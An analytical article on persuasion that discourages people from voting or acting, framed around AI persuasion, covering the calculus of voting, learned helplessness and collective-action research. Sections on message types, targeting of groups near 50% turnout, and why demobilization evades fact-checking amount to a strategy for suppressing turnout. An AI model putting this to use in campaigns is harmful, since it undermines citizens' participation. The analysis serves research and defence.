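# AI persuasion that discourages people from acting

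## What it means to persuade someone not to act

Persuasion towards inaction is communication meant to make people less likely to act, whether or not it changes their opinions. The action may be a vote, a march, a union meeting or a complaint to a regulator, and the usual method is to make it look useless, burdensome, risky or unnecessary. Political campaigns did this long before chatbots existed, but the subject matters more now that conversational AI can move people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* that talking with an AI model for about seven minutes raised the signing of real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points on average. Whether such systems can also talk people out of acting is a separate question that needs some terms of its own.

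Two advertisements from the last week of the 2016 US presidential campaign show the difference between seeking votes for a candidate, as ordinary campaigning does, and discouraging people from voting. In an indictment of February 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that on 3 November the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran false American accounts on social media, paid to promote a post urging readers to "vote for Jill Stein", the Green Party candidate. On election day, five days later, the agency created a Facebook advertisement in the name of a Black American group that called for a boycott of the election and told readers, "Don't go to vote." *Beware* (Kim, 2018), a memo on the agency's advertising, lists overlapping target interests for the boycott advertisement and a "Vote Stein" advertisement of 3 November, including the civil rights movement and African-American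 history, so the agency was addressing much the same audience with both messages.

Many researchers file both under voter suppression, the widest term in this field, which covers any effort to keep chosen groups from voting, whether by rules, threats, deception or messages. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, sort suppression advertisements into four types: election boycott, deception, promotion of a third-party candidate, and attacks on the candidate the audience would normally support. They group these together because they reason that all four break up the opponent's coalition. This grouping makes sense for counting the votes that Hillary Clinton lost, but a person who took the advice to vote for Stein still went to the polls, so third-party promotion is not persuasion towards inaction. An attack on the audience's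 usual candidate may or may not be, since a disappointed supporter may switch candidates or stay at home.

### Four things it is not

Changing someone's opinion is closely related to persuading them not to act, but it doesn't necessarily make them act less. A voter who comes to think a candidate is dishonest and votes for the rival has changed their opinion but still voted.

False voting instructions work differently again, because they stop people from voting without weakening their intention to vote. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues, 2018), an analysis of data that the platforms gave to the US Senate, distinguishes "malicious misdirection" from "turnout depression". Its examples of misdirection include scams about voting by text message and an account that told Clinton supporters they could vote online. People who fall for this may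 believe they have voted, but because they still want to vote, a correction that arrives in time can get them to do so.

Someone who makes a threat creates a penalty for acting, while someone who gives a warning describes a danger that already exists, though they may exaggerate it. Kim and colleagues list violence and intimidation among the historical forms of voter suppression, and bomb threats at polling stations among the tactics in Russia's operation around the 2024 elections. Threats and warnings are sometimes hard to tell apart. Kim and colleagues report that on election day in 2020, voters in battleground states received phone calls telling them to stay safe and stay home. Those words include no stated penalty and no wrong date or address, so whether the call was a threat or discouragement depends on what the listener thought the danger was and who they thought would cause it.

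Legal barriers, such as strict identification rules, keep people from voting whatever anyone says to them. Other practical obstacles have a similar effect: Axios, in *These states had the highest voter turnout in 2024* (2025), points out that some people want to vote and cannot because of work or illness. Persuasion towards inaction leaves the polling place open and the voter able to get there, and works on whether they still want to go. (The law also treats these cases very differently, and leaves much discouragement alone.)

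### Opinions, actions and how to count them

Researchers testing a message can measure attitude outcomes (what people think or feel afterwards) or behavioural outcomes (what they do). Hackenburg and colleagues measured both. They asked UK adults how far they supported a petition, on a seven-point scale, and then gave them the chance to sign it with their real name and email address. In one experiment with 15 versions of the conversation, the versions that raised support most were not the ones that raised signing most (a correlation of 0.05). A second experiment with eight persuasion strategies found a similarly weak correlation (0.18). With so few versions to compare, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation. The gap is more believable, though, because attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already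 supported it but had not yet acted. The experiments encouraged action, so they show only that the two kinds of outcome can move separately. They did not directly test how easily a message could discourage action.

In elections, the behavioural outcome is turnout, the share of people who vote, and the figure depends heavily on which group it is a share of. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025) put 2024 turnout at 65.3% of voting-age citizens. Since 73.6% of those citizens had registered, the same data imply turnout of about 89% among registered people. Pew Research Center (2025) gives 64% of the voting-eligible population. The Census figures come from interviews, and people tend to claim votes they did not cast. Verified turnout, taken from official records of who voted, avoids that problem. This matters a great deal here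 because the effects may be only a point or two. Voting likelihood, a survey respondent's own estimate of their chance of voting, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, is a forecast rather than a behavioural outcome.

Demobilization means lowering participation among people who would otherwise have taken part. Pew Research Center calls people who vote in one election and skip a later one "drop-off voters". Anyone with the voting records can count them, but they may have skipped the election because they moved house, were ill, or disliked the choice. Calling someone demobilized means claiming that they would have voted without the message, and no record of a single person can establish that. Researchers need to compare people who received the message with similar people who did not.

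The remaining term is political efficacy, the belief that one can take part in politics and that taking part has an effect. Political scientists usually divide it into internal efficacy, the belief that one can understand politics and act competently in it, and external efficacy, the belief that the government will respond. Surveys measure both by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. *Political grief and ambiguous loss in a threatened democracy*, a study of Israelis during the judicial reform, used a ten-item questionnaire of this kind. The paper gives one external item as "People like me don't have any say about what the government does". A futility message, which says that action will make no difference, promotes roughly this belief. Low efficacy differs from learned helplessness, the passivity that follows experience of events one could not control, although the two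 can look alike from the outside.

### Keeping every opinion and staying home

People who do not vote often have a view about who should win. Pew checked the voting records of almost 9,000 people after the 2024 election and estimated that Donald Trump would have beaten Kamala Harris by 48% to 45% if every eligible person had voted, a wider margin than the actual one (NHPR, *Trump still would have won in 2024*, 2025). In the survey data in Good Authority's *Trump also captured the support of nonvoters who stayed home*, Trump led by four points among eligible nonvoters. Those who preferred Trump also backed Democratic candidates for the House and Senate more often than actual voters did, so their preferences were specific enough to differ between offices.

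Some people who don't vote have no settled opinion to act on. The Partnership for Public Service's *Nonvoters are less trusting of the federal government than voters* reports a survey in which 32% of non-voters said they did not know whether they supported the Trump administration's changes to the federal government, compared with 4% of voters. Even when a non-voter does have a preference, that does not show that anyone persuaded them not to vote.

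A German case comes closer to showing how that could happen. *The policy of strategic demobilisation* covers the years from 2009 to 2013, when the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) moved their social policy nearer to that of their rivals, the Social Democrats (SPD). The aim was to give SPD supporters less reason to vote, and the paper's data suggest that the strategy was fairly successful. An SPD supporter who stayed at home for this reason could still prefer the SPD and want the same pensions and labour law, but the election result would make less difference to them.

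*Taxes and Turnout* (2021) models this logic formally. Each party chooses a platform both to bring out its own supporters and to keep the other side's supporters at home. The party that is ahead cares more about keeping opponents at home, so it may adopt policies that they like. Tax policy in the model typically ends up in line with the interests of the voters who stay away. These voters lose influence over who governs but may get a good part of what they wanted, unlike the Black readers of the boycott advertisement, who got no such concessions.

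### Why some treat it as a separate risk

One reason to treat persuasion towards inaction separately from other persuasion is that it can work without changing anyone's opinion about candidates or issues. A researcher who asks people whom they support before and after a message, and finds no change, may conclude that the message failed even though some of them have dropped their plan to vote.

The sender also does not need to make a false claim. The German strategy involved a real change of policy. Even in the boycott advertisement, only the sender's identity was false. The text gave a judgement (that no candidate represented Black people) and an instruction, and a fact-checker can do little with either. This is probably the strongest practical reason, since many defences against political manipulation look for false statements.

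Successful persuasion not to act also looks like ordinary apathy. According to Census data in USAFacts' *Why don't people vote?*, 20% of registered people who did not vote in 2024 said they were not interested, 18% said they were too busy and 15% disliked the candidates or issues. Someone discouraged by a persuasive message could give any of these answers. In an analysis by Pew Research Center, the share of registered non-voters who blamed the candidates or issues rose from 13% in 2012 to 25% in 2016. Russian accounts were disparaging the candidates during the 2016 campaign, but registered voters were also unusually dissatisfied with the choice for reasons that did not depend on Russia, so the rise does not show how much the accounts contributed, if anything. The reasons people give also depend on how the question is worded. The USAFacts summary does not list the belief that one's vote would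 change nothing, but Pew Research Center's *Voters' and nonvoters' experiences with the 2024 election* reports that this was a common answer when respondents were offered it.

Finally, the person affected has nothing specific to notice or take back. Someone who goes to the wrong polling place learns that they had bad information, but someone who stayed home because voting seemed pointless feels that the decision was their own. Many non-voters do regret not voting. In Pew figures that Governing reported in December 2024, 42% wished that they had voted, while 57% had no regrets. But even those who regret it are unlikely to see that a message influenced them, and by then the election is over.

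### The case that it is ordinary belief change

The opposing view is that this is ordinary persuasion aimed at a different belief. People abstain because they think that voting achieves nothing, is too much trouble, or is beyond them, and changing those beliefs changes their behaviour. Much of political science explains participation this way. *Exploring the Relationship Between Non-institutionalized Political Participation and Political Efficacy* says that in traditional models psychological dispositions predict behaviour, and cites an election survey of German adults in which internal efficacy predicted conventional participation three and seven years later. *How Internal Political Efficacy Translates Political Knowledge Into Political Participation* sets out a finer distinction that psychologists make, between expecting that an act will lead to some outcome and being convinced that one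 can carry it out. On this view both are beliefs, and a futility message attacks the first, which researchers can ask about in a survey. The claim that "no belief need change" would then be true only of beliefs about candidates and issues.

The experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues are only weak evidence against the belief account, even though attitudes and actions changed separately in them. The attitudes measured were support for the petition and for the organisation behind it. A defender of the belief account can reply that the relevant belief was that signing would do some good, and that a rise in this belief could explain the signatures.

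Two difficulties remain for the opposing view. The first is that belief can follow behaviour. A person who skips an election may decide afterwards that it never mattered, in which case abstaining is partly the cause of their low efficacy. A survey that finds the two together cannot show which came first, and panel studies like the German one help without settling it. The second is that some inaction involves hardly any judgement. In the Census data for 2024, 4% of registered non-voters had forgotten to vote. Someone whom a campaign deliberately distracts may end election day with the same beliefs they started with, including that they ought to vote.

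The opposing view is probably right about most futility and cost messages and wrong about distraction. This is less of a compromise than it sounds, because a study of candidate support would never measure the beliefs in question.

The disagreement affects both testing and remedies. If discouragement works through beliefs about how useful and how burdensome acting is, researchers can detect much of it cheaply by adding efficacy questions to the surveys they already run. If it doesn't, they have to observe what people do, which is slower and, for voting, requires official records. As for remedies, someone who falsely believes a race is already decided needs better information, while someone who forgot to vote needs a reminder.

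Honest discouragement is the hardest case. A friend who says that a seat is safe, or that a planned march is likely to turn violent, may be right, and may keep someone at home. If persuading someone not to act is like any other change of belief, it should be judged by whether the claim is true and the speaker is honest about the evidence. Those who regard it as a separate risk will also want to know who chose the audience and whether the aim was to inform those people or to keep them from voting.

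## How a message can lower the chance that someone votes

If discouragement works mainly by changing beliefs about voting, the next thing to know is which beliefs, and how much each one matters. Political scientists usually start from a formula known as the calculus of voting. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, supplied the core of it by supposing that citizens vote for whichever party they believe will benefit them more. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, then took up an awkward result of this approach, which is that voting usually costs more than the voter can expect to get back. Their version is:

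R = pB − C + D

R is the net benefit of voting to one person, who votes if R is above zero. The chance that this person's vote decides the result is p, and B is how much better things would be if their side won. C is the cost of voting, which includes time, travel, registration and the effort of learning about the candidates. D is what the person gets from voting itself, such as the feeling of having done their duty or the pleasure of backing a favourite.

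### What a single vote is worth

In a US presidential election, one vote decides the result only if the voter's state would otherwise tie and the winner needs that state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probabilities of these two conditions for each state, using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The average chance was 1 in 60 million, and the highest, in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, was about 1 in 10 million. The chance varies widely between elections and states. For 2016, Gelman (2016) gave 1 in a million for New Hampshire and Colorado and 1 in a billion or less for the safest states, though he acknowledged that the numbers in the billions were speculative. Eric Neyman's *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* estimated the chance for a Pennsylvania vote at 1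 in 3 million, and when Neyman redid the estimate a week before election day, he got about 1 in a million.

Suppose that a purely self-interested voter would gain $10,000 from having the right president. At 1 in 60 million, pB is about a sixtieth of a cent, and even at 1 in a million it is only one cent. A bus fare costs more than that. (Goodin and Roberts open their 1975 article *The Ethical Voter* with a remark by a character of B. F. Skinner's, that a man is likelier to die on the way to the polls than to cast the deciding ballot.)

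Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, kept this arithmetic but included other people's benefit in B. Take an election with n voters in which each of two candidates is expected to get between 47% and 53%. The margin can fall anywhere in a range about 0.12n votes wide, so the chance of an exact tie is roughly 1/(0.12n). Suppose that electing the better candidate would be worth $10 to each of the N residents, and that a third of them vote. The expected gain from one vote is $10 × N ÷ (0.12 × N/3), which is $250. N cancels out, so the result is the same in small and large countries. Someone who cares a tenth as much about strangers as about themselves would still value the vote at $25.

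The 2008 odds give a lower figure. A benefit of $10 for each of roughly 300 million Americans totals $3 billion, so a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth $50. A vote in the closest states that year was worth $300, while one with a 1 in a billion chance would be worth $3.

The $10 is the least well-supported number in this estimate. *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, criticizes effective altruists, who try to measure how much good a charity does before they give, for often just assigning a value to the gap between two candidates. Doubt about which candidate is better also reduces the expected benefit quickly. If a voter is only 60% sure, and the difference is $10 a head either way, the expected benefit is $2 a head and the $250 becomes $50. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change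 the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, also stress that the argument needs both a large enough payoff and a large enough probability.

Estimates of p, the chance that one vote decides the election, have varied far more. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites theoretical models whose estimates for a US presidential election range from about 1 in the square root of n, the number of voters, to 1 in 10^2659. Ord also proves that p cannot be much lower than 1 in n unless the result is a foregone conclusion. Gelman (2024) discusses the proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. It assumes only that the probabilities of different vote shares form a single peak, and the lower bound is twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by n. In a safe state, the underdog has little chance of winning, so the bound is very low.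 Gelman's example is California, where the chance of a tie is far below 1 in 20 million.

On balance, the reply works for a voter who cares about other people, has good grounds for preferring one side and lives where the election is competitive. Many voters do not meet all three conditions, and someone sending a message can try to undermine any of them.

### Which term each message works on

B is multiplied by p, while C and D count in full. For the self-interested voter above, cutting p to zero would lower the expected benefit of voting by only a sixtieth of a cent, so a message that voting is futile should have almost no effect on a selfish person who knows the odds. It can still work on people who vote for the sake of others, who overestimate their chance of deciding the result, or whose satisfaction in voting depends on feeling that their vote counts.

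The message "Your vote cannot matter" targets p, the chance that one vote decides the election. It is hard to rebut because a single vote almost never decides a national election. But close races do happen. Edlin and colleagues count more than 500 US congressional elections in the past century that were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. A more sophisticated version of the message holds that courts and recounts settle close races anyway. Gelman replies that a single vote can trigger the recount. The message is usually misleading because the sender asks each voter to think only about their own ballot, while hoping that thousands will stay home and change the result.

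If such a message kept many people from voting, it would become less true. When turnout halves, the chance that any one remaining vote decides the election roughly doubles, so voting becomes more worthwhile for people who care about the result. Edlin and colleagues use this feedback to explain why turnout settles at a substantial level. The feedback depends on people noticing that others have dropped out, which they may not do before the polls close.

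Telling people "Your side has already won" also lowers p, though the message is pleasant to hear. If the underdog's chance of winning falls from 50% to 10%, Ord's lower bound on p falls to a fifth of what it was. Because p is the same for both sides, a sender who wants to keep only the leader's supporters at home has to reach them without also discouraging the challenger's. The message may also raise D, because some people enjoy voting with a crowd. *'Rational' Theories of Voter Turnout* (Geys 2006) describes a theory in which the pleasure of backing a candidate at first grows with the number of others who do. Experiments on closeness and forecasts are needed to show whether the fall in p or the rise in D has the larger effect on turnout.

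The message "the candidates are the same" is meant to lower B. If a voter comes to see no difference between the parties, B is zero, and the closeness of the race and the number of people it affects no longer matter. The German Christian Democrats narrowed the difference by moving their policies towards those of the Social Democrats, but a message can try to make the parties seem alike without any change in policy. Creating enough doubt about which party is better has the same effect as convincing voters that the parties are identical.

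"Neither of them represents you" sounds similar, but the basic formula doesn't explain well why it would discourage voting. Suppose two parties sit at 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A voter at 4 is 0 and 2 points away from them, while a voter at 0 is 4 and 6 points away. The gap is 2 in both cases, so if B depends only on the gap, both people have the same reason to vote. Geys notes that Downs's version even predicts higher turnout at the extremes. Yet many people say they abstain because no party represents them. Geys reports that one way to fix this is to base B on the relative difference between the parties, which is much smaller for the voter at 0. A message can then lower B by making both parties seem further away, as the Russian boycott advertisement tried to do with Black voters.

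Talk of queues and trouble at the polls raises C. C is usually small on election day, but for many people so is the motive to vote, and a credible report of a two-hour wait may be enough to keep them home. A message can also raise C by pointing to a better use of the time. *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, a guest post on the blog Bet On It, argues that most people should move the time they spend on politics, including voting, to more effective ways of helping others. This is honest discouragement. It accepts the altruistic premise of Edlin and colleagues but disputes whether voting is a good use of the time. The argument is stronger against spending hours following the news than against a short trip to vote in a close state.

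The message "Voting legitimises a bad system" acts on D and may be the most powerful of these messages in principle, because it can make D negative. People who vote out of duty don't do so because they expect to decide the election, so a message about p, the chance of doing that, doesn't move them. But if they come to believe that voting makes them complicit in a bad system, their sense of duty becomes a reason to stay at home. D also includes the satisfaction of expressing who one is, and a boycott offers that satisfaction to people who don't vote.

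Real messages usually affect more than one term. A story about chaos at polling stations suggests a long wait (C) and may also suggest that officials will lose the ballots (p) or that the election is a sham (D).

### Who is close enough to the line to be moved

R differs from person to person, and a message changes someone's behaviour only if it moves their R from just above zero to just below it. In a simple threshold model, willingness to vote in a group follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and everyone above a fixed threshold votes. If the average lies m standard deviations above the threshold, turnout is Φ(m), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below m. Now suppose a message lowers everyone's willingness by a very small amount, 0.05 standard deviations.

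In a group with 50% turnout, m is 0. The message lowers m to −0.05, and turnout falls to 48.0%. In a group with 90% turnout, the same message lowers m from 1.28 to 1.23, and turnout falls to 89.1%. The drop is 2.0 percentage points in the first group and 0.9 in the second because more people are close to the threshold when it is in the middle of the bell curve.

| Turnout before | Turnout after | Fall (pp) | Share of the group's voters lost |
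|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2% | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 30% | 28.3% | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 2.0 | 4.0% |
| 70% | 68.2% | 1.8 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 98% | 97.7% | 0.3 | 0.3% |

A sender who pays for each person reached gets the most abstentions for the money by targeting groups that vote about half the time. Groups that seldom vote lose fewer votes per person reached but a larger share of the votes they would otherwise cast, so they may be harmed more as a group. Geys lists younger people, poorer people, those with less education and those without a party among the less frequent voters. In the 2024 election, the same push would have lowered turnout by about 1.9 percentage points among voting-age citizens, 65% of whom voted, and by about 1.0 point among registered people, 89% of whom voted.

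This also explains why a study of committed voters will probably find little. Their willingness to vote can fall as much as anyone else's and still stay well above the threshold. If the study asks how likely they are to vote, many will give the highest possible answer both before and after the message. This ceiling can affect AI studies as much as any others. Measuring verified turnout avoids the ceiling, but the study still needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of this push at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 9,900 people in each of two groups at 50% turnout, 18,000 at 90% and 50,000 at 98%. A study of a few hundred regular voters would therefore probably find no significant effect even if the message worked.

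The model has two weaknesses. First, a group can have 50% turnout because half its members always vote and half never do. Almost nobody in that group is near the threshold, so a message would have almost no effect. Past voting records help identify such groups because they separate occasional voters from habitual ones. Second, the model assumes that a message pushes everyone equally, which is doubtful. People with a strong sense of duty may dismiss it, which would make the gap between committed and wavering voters wider than the table shows.

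### One vote or two

Suppose candidate X leads Y by 100 votes. If one of Y's supporters stays home, the lead grows to 101. If that supporter votes for X instead, the lead grows to 102, because Y loses a vote and X gains one. If the supporter votes for a minor candidate, the lead grows by one, the same as if they had abstained, which is why it made sense for the Russian campaign to promote both Jill Stein and a boycott.

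An abstention moves the margin by one vote and a switch moves it by two, so demobilizing is the cheaper strategy when an abstention costs less than half as much to produce as a switch. If reaching someone costs the same either way, the discouraging message has to succeed more than twice as often as the persuasive one. Suppose a campaign can reach 1,000 of its opponent's supporters. If one message would keep 30 of them at home and another would get 12 to switch, the first gains 30 votes on the margin and the second gains 24. If 16 would switch, the second gains 32. Neyman guessed in 2024 that one extra swing-state vote for Kamala Harris would cost about $1,000. At that price, an abstention by an opponent's supporter would be worth up to $1,000 to a campaign, and a switch up to $2,000.

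Loyal partisans who vote irregularly are the most likely targets for demobilizing. They may be close to not voting, yet nowhere near supporting the other side. Converting them means moving them past indifference, and a recent convert who only slightly prefers the new party has a small B and may not turn out for it. For undecided people who always vote, persuasion is a better use of effort.

Discouraging people from voting can also keep the sender's own supporters at home, a risk that trying to convert them mostly avoids. If a message lowers turnout equally among everyone who sees it, and the audience is 60% opponents and 40% supporters, every 100 abstentions give the sender a net gain of only 20 votes. With 90% opponents the net gain is 80 votes, and with 50% it is zero. The strategy therefore depends on knowing who people support, and cheap data about individuals makes it more attractive.

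### Does the model explain anything?

The usual complaint about the calculus of voting is that D alone explains why people vote. Since pB is close to zero for a self-interested voter, the formula reduces to R = D − C, so people vote because they like voting. Geys points out that one can explain any action this way by choosing the right assumptions afterwards, and that the explanation no longer involves the election. In the introduction to *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, Downs had already warned against concluding that all behaviour is rational because people must have had some reason for it. He counted voting as rational only if it aimed at selecting a government. By that standard, a man who votes for the party he likes less to avoid a quarrel with his wife is politically irrational, and many of the motives included in D would not count as rational either.

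Ordeshook (2006) says that he and Riker mainly wanted their original article to show that people respond to how competitive an election is. He also thinks it is one-sided to complain about D, the satisfaction people get from voting, when nobody objects to hunger as an explanation of why people go to restaurants. This is a fair point about private motives in general, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint, because we can tell whether someone is hungry without watching them enter a restaurant. Explaining turnout by D requires similar evidence that doesn't come from whether people vote.

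A better defence of the model is that it predicts changes in turnout well, even though it predicts overall turnout badly. Turnout tends to fall when voting becomes harder and to rise when the race is close or the office important, as the formula implies. Edlin and colleagues add a way to distinguish the motives for voting. In the formula, p, the chance that one vote decides the election, multiplies a concern for other people's welfare but not a sense of duty, so only concern for others should make people readier to vote in a close race. Real elections don't test this cleanly, because campaigns and journalists also work harder when a race is close, which could raise turnout even if no voter thinks about p. Gelman, who has spent years calculating these probabilities, does not believe that economic rationality is why people vote.

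Other theories of why people vote predict different effects from the same message. Turnout varies with how close an election is, which counts against some political scientists' suggestion that people vote to avoid the regret of seeing their side lose by a single ballot. Such voters would ignore the odds, so neither closeness nor a message about p would affect whether they voted. Geys prefers models in which people learn from experience or act as members of groups. In those models, a message might discourage someone more by suggesting that their friends are staying at home than by discussing the odds.

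The objection succeeds against the formula as an explanation of why people vote at all. The formula is still useful for studying discouragement, because it gives usable predictions about whether a message will make a particular person more or less likely to vote. Researchers need to commit to these predictions in advance, because anyone can say afterward that a successful message must have lowered D. To test the predictions, they would have to ask people before and after the message about duty, the cost of voting, the gap between the parties and the closeness of the race, and then check who voted.

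## Helplessness and the belief that action is useless

In the calculus of voting, the belief that voting is useless is an estimate of the odds that one vote will change the result, and a person can revise it when they get better information. Psychologists have studied a more persistent kind of passivity, called learned helplessness, in which animals and people stop trying even when trying would work. If a message could produce that state, correcting the message afterwards might do little good, so it matters what causes helplessness and whether a message alone can do it.

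### From dogs to students

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Seligman and Maier strapped two groups of eight dogs into harnesses and gave each dog 64 electric shocks. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the second group received shocks of matching length, but their panel did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage. A day later, the researchers put each dog in a two-compartment box, where it could escape a new shock by jumping over a barrier.

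Six of the eight dogs that had lacked control failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. Only one untreated dog and none of the dogs whose panel had worked did as badly. When the researchers retested the six a week later, five failed on every trial.

Because the first two groups received the same shocks, pain alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did affected when a shock ended, and so had lost the incentive to try. Some of them jumped the barrier and escaped the shock, but then endured the shocks on later trials. In a second experiment, dogs that had first learned to escape in the box kept escaping after a session of inescapable shocks in the harness. The researchers later named this protection "immunization".

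Under the theory, an animal has control over an outcome if anything it does makes that outcome more or less likely than if it hadn't acted. The chance that one vote decides an election is also a comparison between acting and not acting. The dogs learned from experience that nothing they did changed the probability of the outcome, and a futility message makes the same claim in words about its audience's actions.

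*Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (Hiroto, 1974) reports a human version with 96 psychology students and a loud tone in place of the shocks. One group could stop the tone by pressing a button, a second group had a button that did nothing, and a third skipped this stage. All three groups then had to work out how to stop the tone by sliding a knob to one side or the other. Students whose button had done nothing failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage. Hiroto did not match the noise between the two button groups as carefully as Seligman and Maier had matched the shocks, so the students who couldn't stop the tone heard much more of it. But the two groups rated the tone about equally unpleasant, which makes the extra noise a less likely explanation for the failures.

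Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that the effect also carried over between different kinds of tasks. People who had worked on insoluble problems later failed to escape noise, and people who had sat through inescapable noise later failed to solve anagrams. This result makes helplessness relevant to politics because it suggests that defeat in one area of life could make people passive in another.

### Two revisions of the theory

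The original theory of learned helplessness could not explain why, after a failure, some people gave up on everything while others gave up only on the task in front of them. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned helplessness in humans*, argued that the effect depends on how people explain the failure to themselves. If they think the cause will last, their helplessness lasts longer. If they think it affects many situations, they become passive in more of them, and if they blame themselves, they also lose self-esteem.

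A resident who loses a planning dispute may well try again if she blames one hostile official who is about to retire, but she may not bother with a petition about anything if she blames the way all governments work. This version of the theory suggests that a persuader, who cannot create the defeat with a message, could still discourage people by blaming a defeat they have already suffered on a lasting and general cause.

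In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed the central claim of their original theory, concluding that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged bad events and that control prevents it. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) set out the evidence, most of it from rats, in *From helplessness to controllability*. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in the brainstem, which makes the animal passive even if it has not learned that it is helpless. If the animal learns that it has control, part of the prefrontal cortex detects this and damps down the brainstem response.

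Two experiments support this reading particularly well. When researchers silenced the prefrontal area in rats that could end the shocks by turning a wheel, the rats still learned to turn it, but afterwards they behaved like rats that could not end the shocks. When researchers activated the same area in rats that could not escape, those rats later escaped normally. Being able to end shocks in adolescence also protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later.

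The neuroscience does not apply easily to citizens. Most of the work used male rats, and in female rats control over the shocks did not give the same protection, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit. Still, the revision shifts attention from how people learn that their efforts fail, which the old account treated as the cause of passivity, to whether they have ever seen their efforts succeed.

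### Whether words can do the same

Hiroto's experiment comes closest in this early research to testing a message. Before the second task, Hiroto told half of the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and told the other half that the task was a guessing game that the experimenter controlled. The "guessing game" students responded more slowly and prevented the tone altogether on an average of 3.2 trials, compared with 6.1 for the other half. But they did not show the defining sign of helplessness, failing to escape the tone, any more often than the other students.

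Experience also outweighed words when the words were encouraging. In Hiroto's experiment, all the students were told they could do something to stop the tone. Those who had been through the inescapable stage heard this before both tasks. It was true the second time, but they still failed to stop the tone on more than half of the trials.

There are other reasons to doubt that a message could produce helplessness by itself. The students sat through 30 bursts of noise and the dogs through 64 shocks, whereas a person can read a discouraging post in a few seconds and scroll on. The effect was also often brief. Baratta and colleagues put it at two to three days, although the dogs that failed again after a week are an exception. Under the revised theory the case for a purely verbal route is weaker still, because the passivity comes from prolonged unpleasant events, and being told about such events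 is rarely as bad as living through them. (A government can arrange the events themselves, which gives it a means that an advertiser lacks.)

A message might still weaken the protection that comes from past success. The rats with a silenced prefrontal area ended every shock themselves but got no benefit from doing so. Similarly, people who helped win a campaign may get little confidence from the victory if a message later persuades them that the other side would have given in anyway. This is speculation from an analogy, but researchers could test it by giving people a real success and varying the explanation they hear for it.

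A message alone can probably make people believe that acting is useless. It can probably also deepen or spread helplessness that people already have from experience. If so, communities that have long been ignored would be the most vulnerable audience.

### Helpless, unconvinced or cynical

Helplessness, cynicism and the belief that action is useless can each stop a person from acting. Suppose three tenants in a damp building have stopped complaining to the council, which has just set up a complaints office that works.

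The first person has complained for years without an answer. She does not try the new office, and if a neighbour files a complaint for her and the council repairs the wall, she may still not file the next one. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) described motivational, cognitive and emotional effects of uncontrollable events, so her problem is more than a mistaken opinion about the council.

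The second tenant has never complained, because he has heard that the council ignores everyone. What stops him is a belief about what complaining achieves, so he will probably file a complaint once he sees that his neighbour's wall is dry. Futility messages are mainly aimed at people like him, and accurate information is a good remedy.

The third thinks the landlord, the council and the organisers of the tenants' association are all out for themselves. She may accept that complaints get walls repaired, but suspects the organisers want the credit or her membership fee. Evidence from any of them will not persuade her, because she distrusts them. Cynicism doesn't always lead to inaction, though. A person who despises everyone in office may vote for an outsider or join a protest against them all.

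All three tenants would probably give the same answer to a standard survey question about political efficacy. To tell them apart, a researcher could show them good evidence that complaining works, ask whether they believe it, and see whether they complain. The first might believe it and not act, the second would believe it and act, and the third would question the source.

### How much efficacy matters for protest

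Believing that action is useless can reduce action only to the extent that people act because they expect results. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined the results of many studies of protest to compare three motives: a sense of injustice, identification with the group, and efficacy, which here mostly means the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together. The table gives each motive's average correlation with collective action, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

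| Motive | Independent samples | All measures of action | Intentions only | Behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 65 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Efficacy | 53 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 64 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The behaviour column matters most here, and it includes people's own reports of what they had done. A correlation of 0.25 means differences in efficacy account for about 6% of the differences in behaviour. The correlation is weaker for behaviour than for intentions, as one would expect, but this difference is uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant once van Zomeren and colleagues took account of the type of study.

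These figures allow a rough guess at the effect of a futility message. If the whole correlation is causal, lowering someone's sense of efficacy by one standard deviation would lower their tendency to act by a quarter of a standard deviation. A single message would probably lower efficacy by a fifth of a standard deviation at most, which would lower the tendency to act by 0.05 standard deviations. In the simple threshold model of turnout, a drop of that size reduced participation from 50% to 48%. The effect on any one person is small, but it could decide a close contest.

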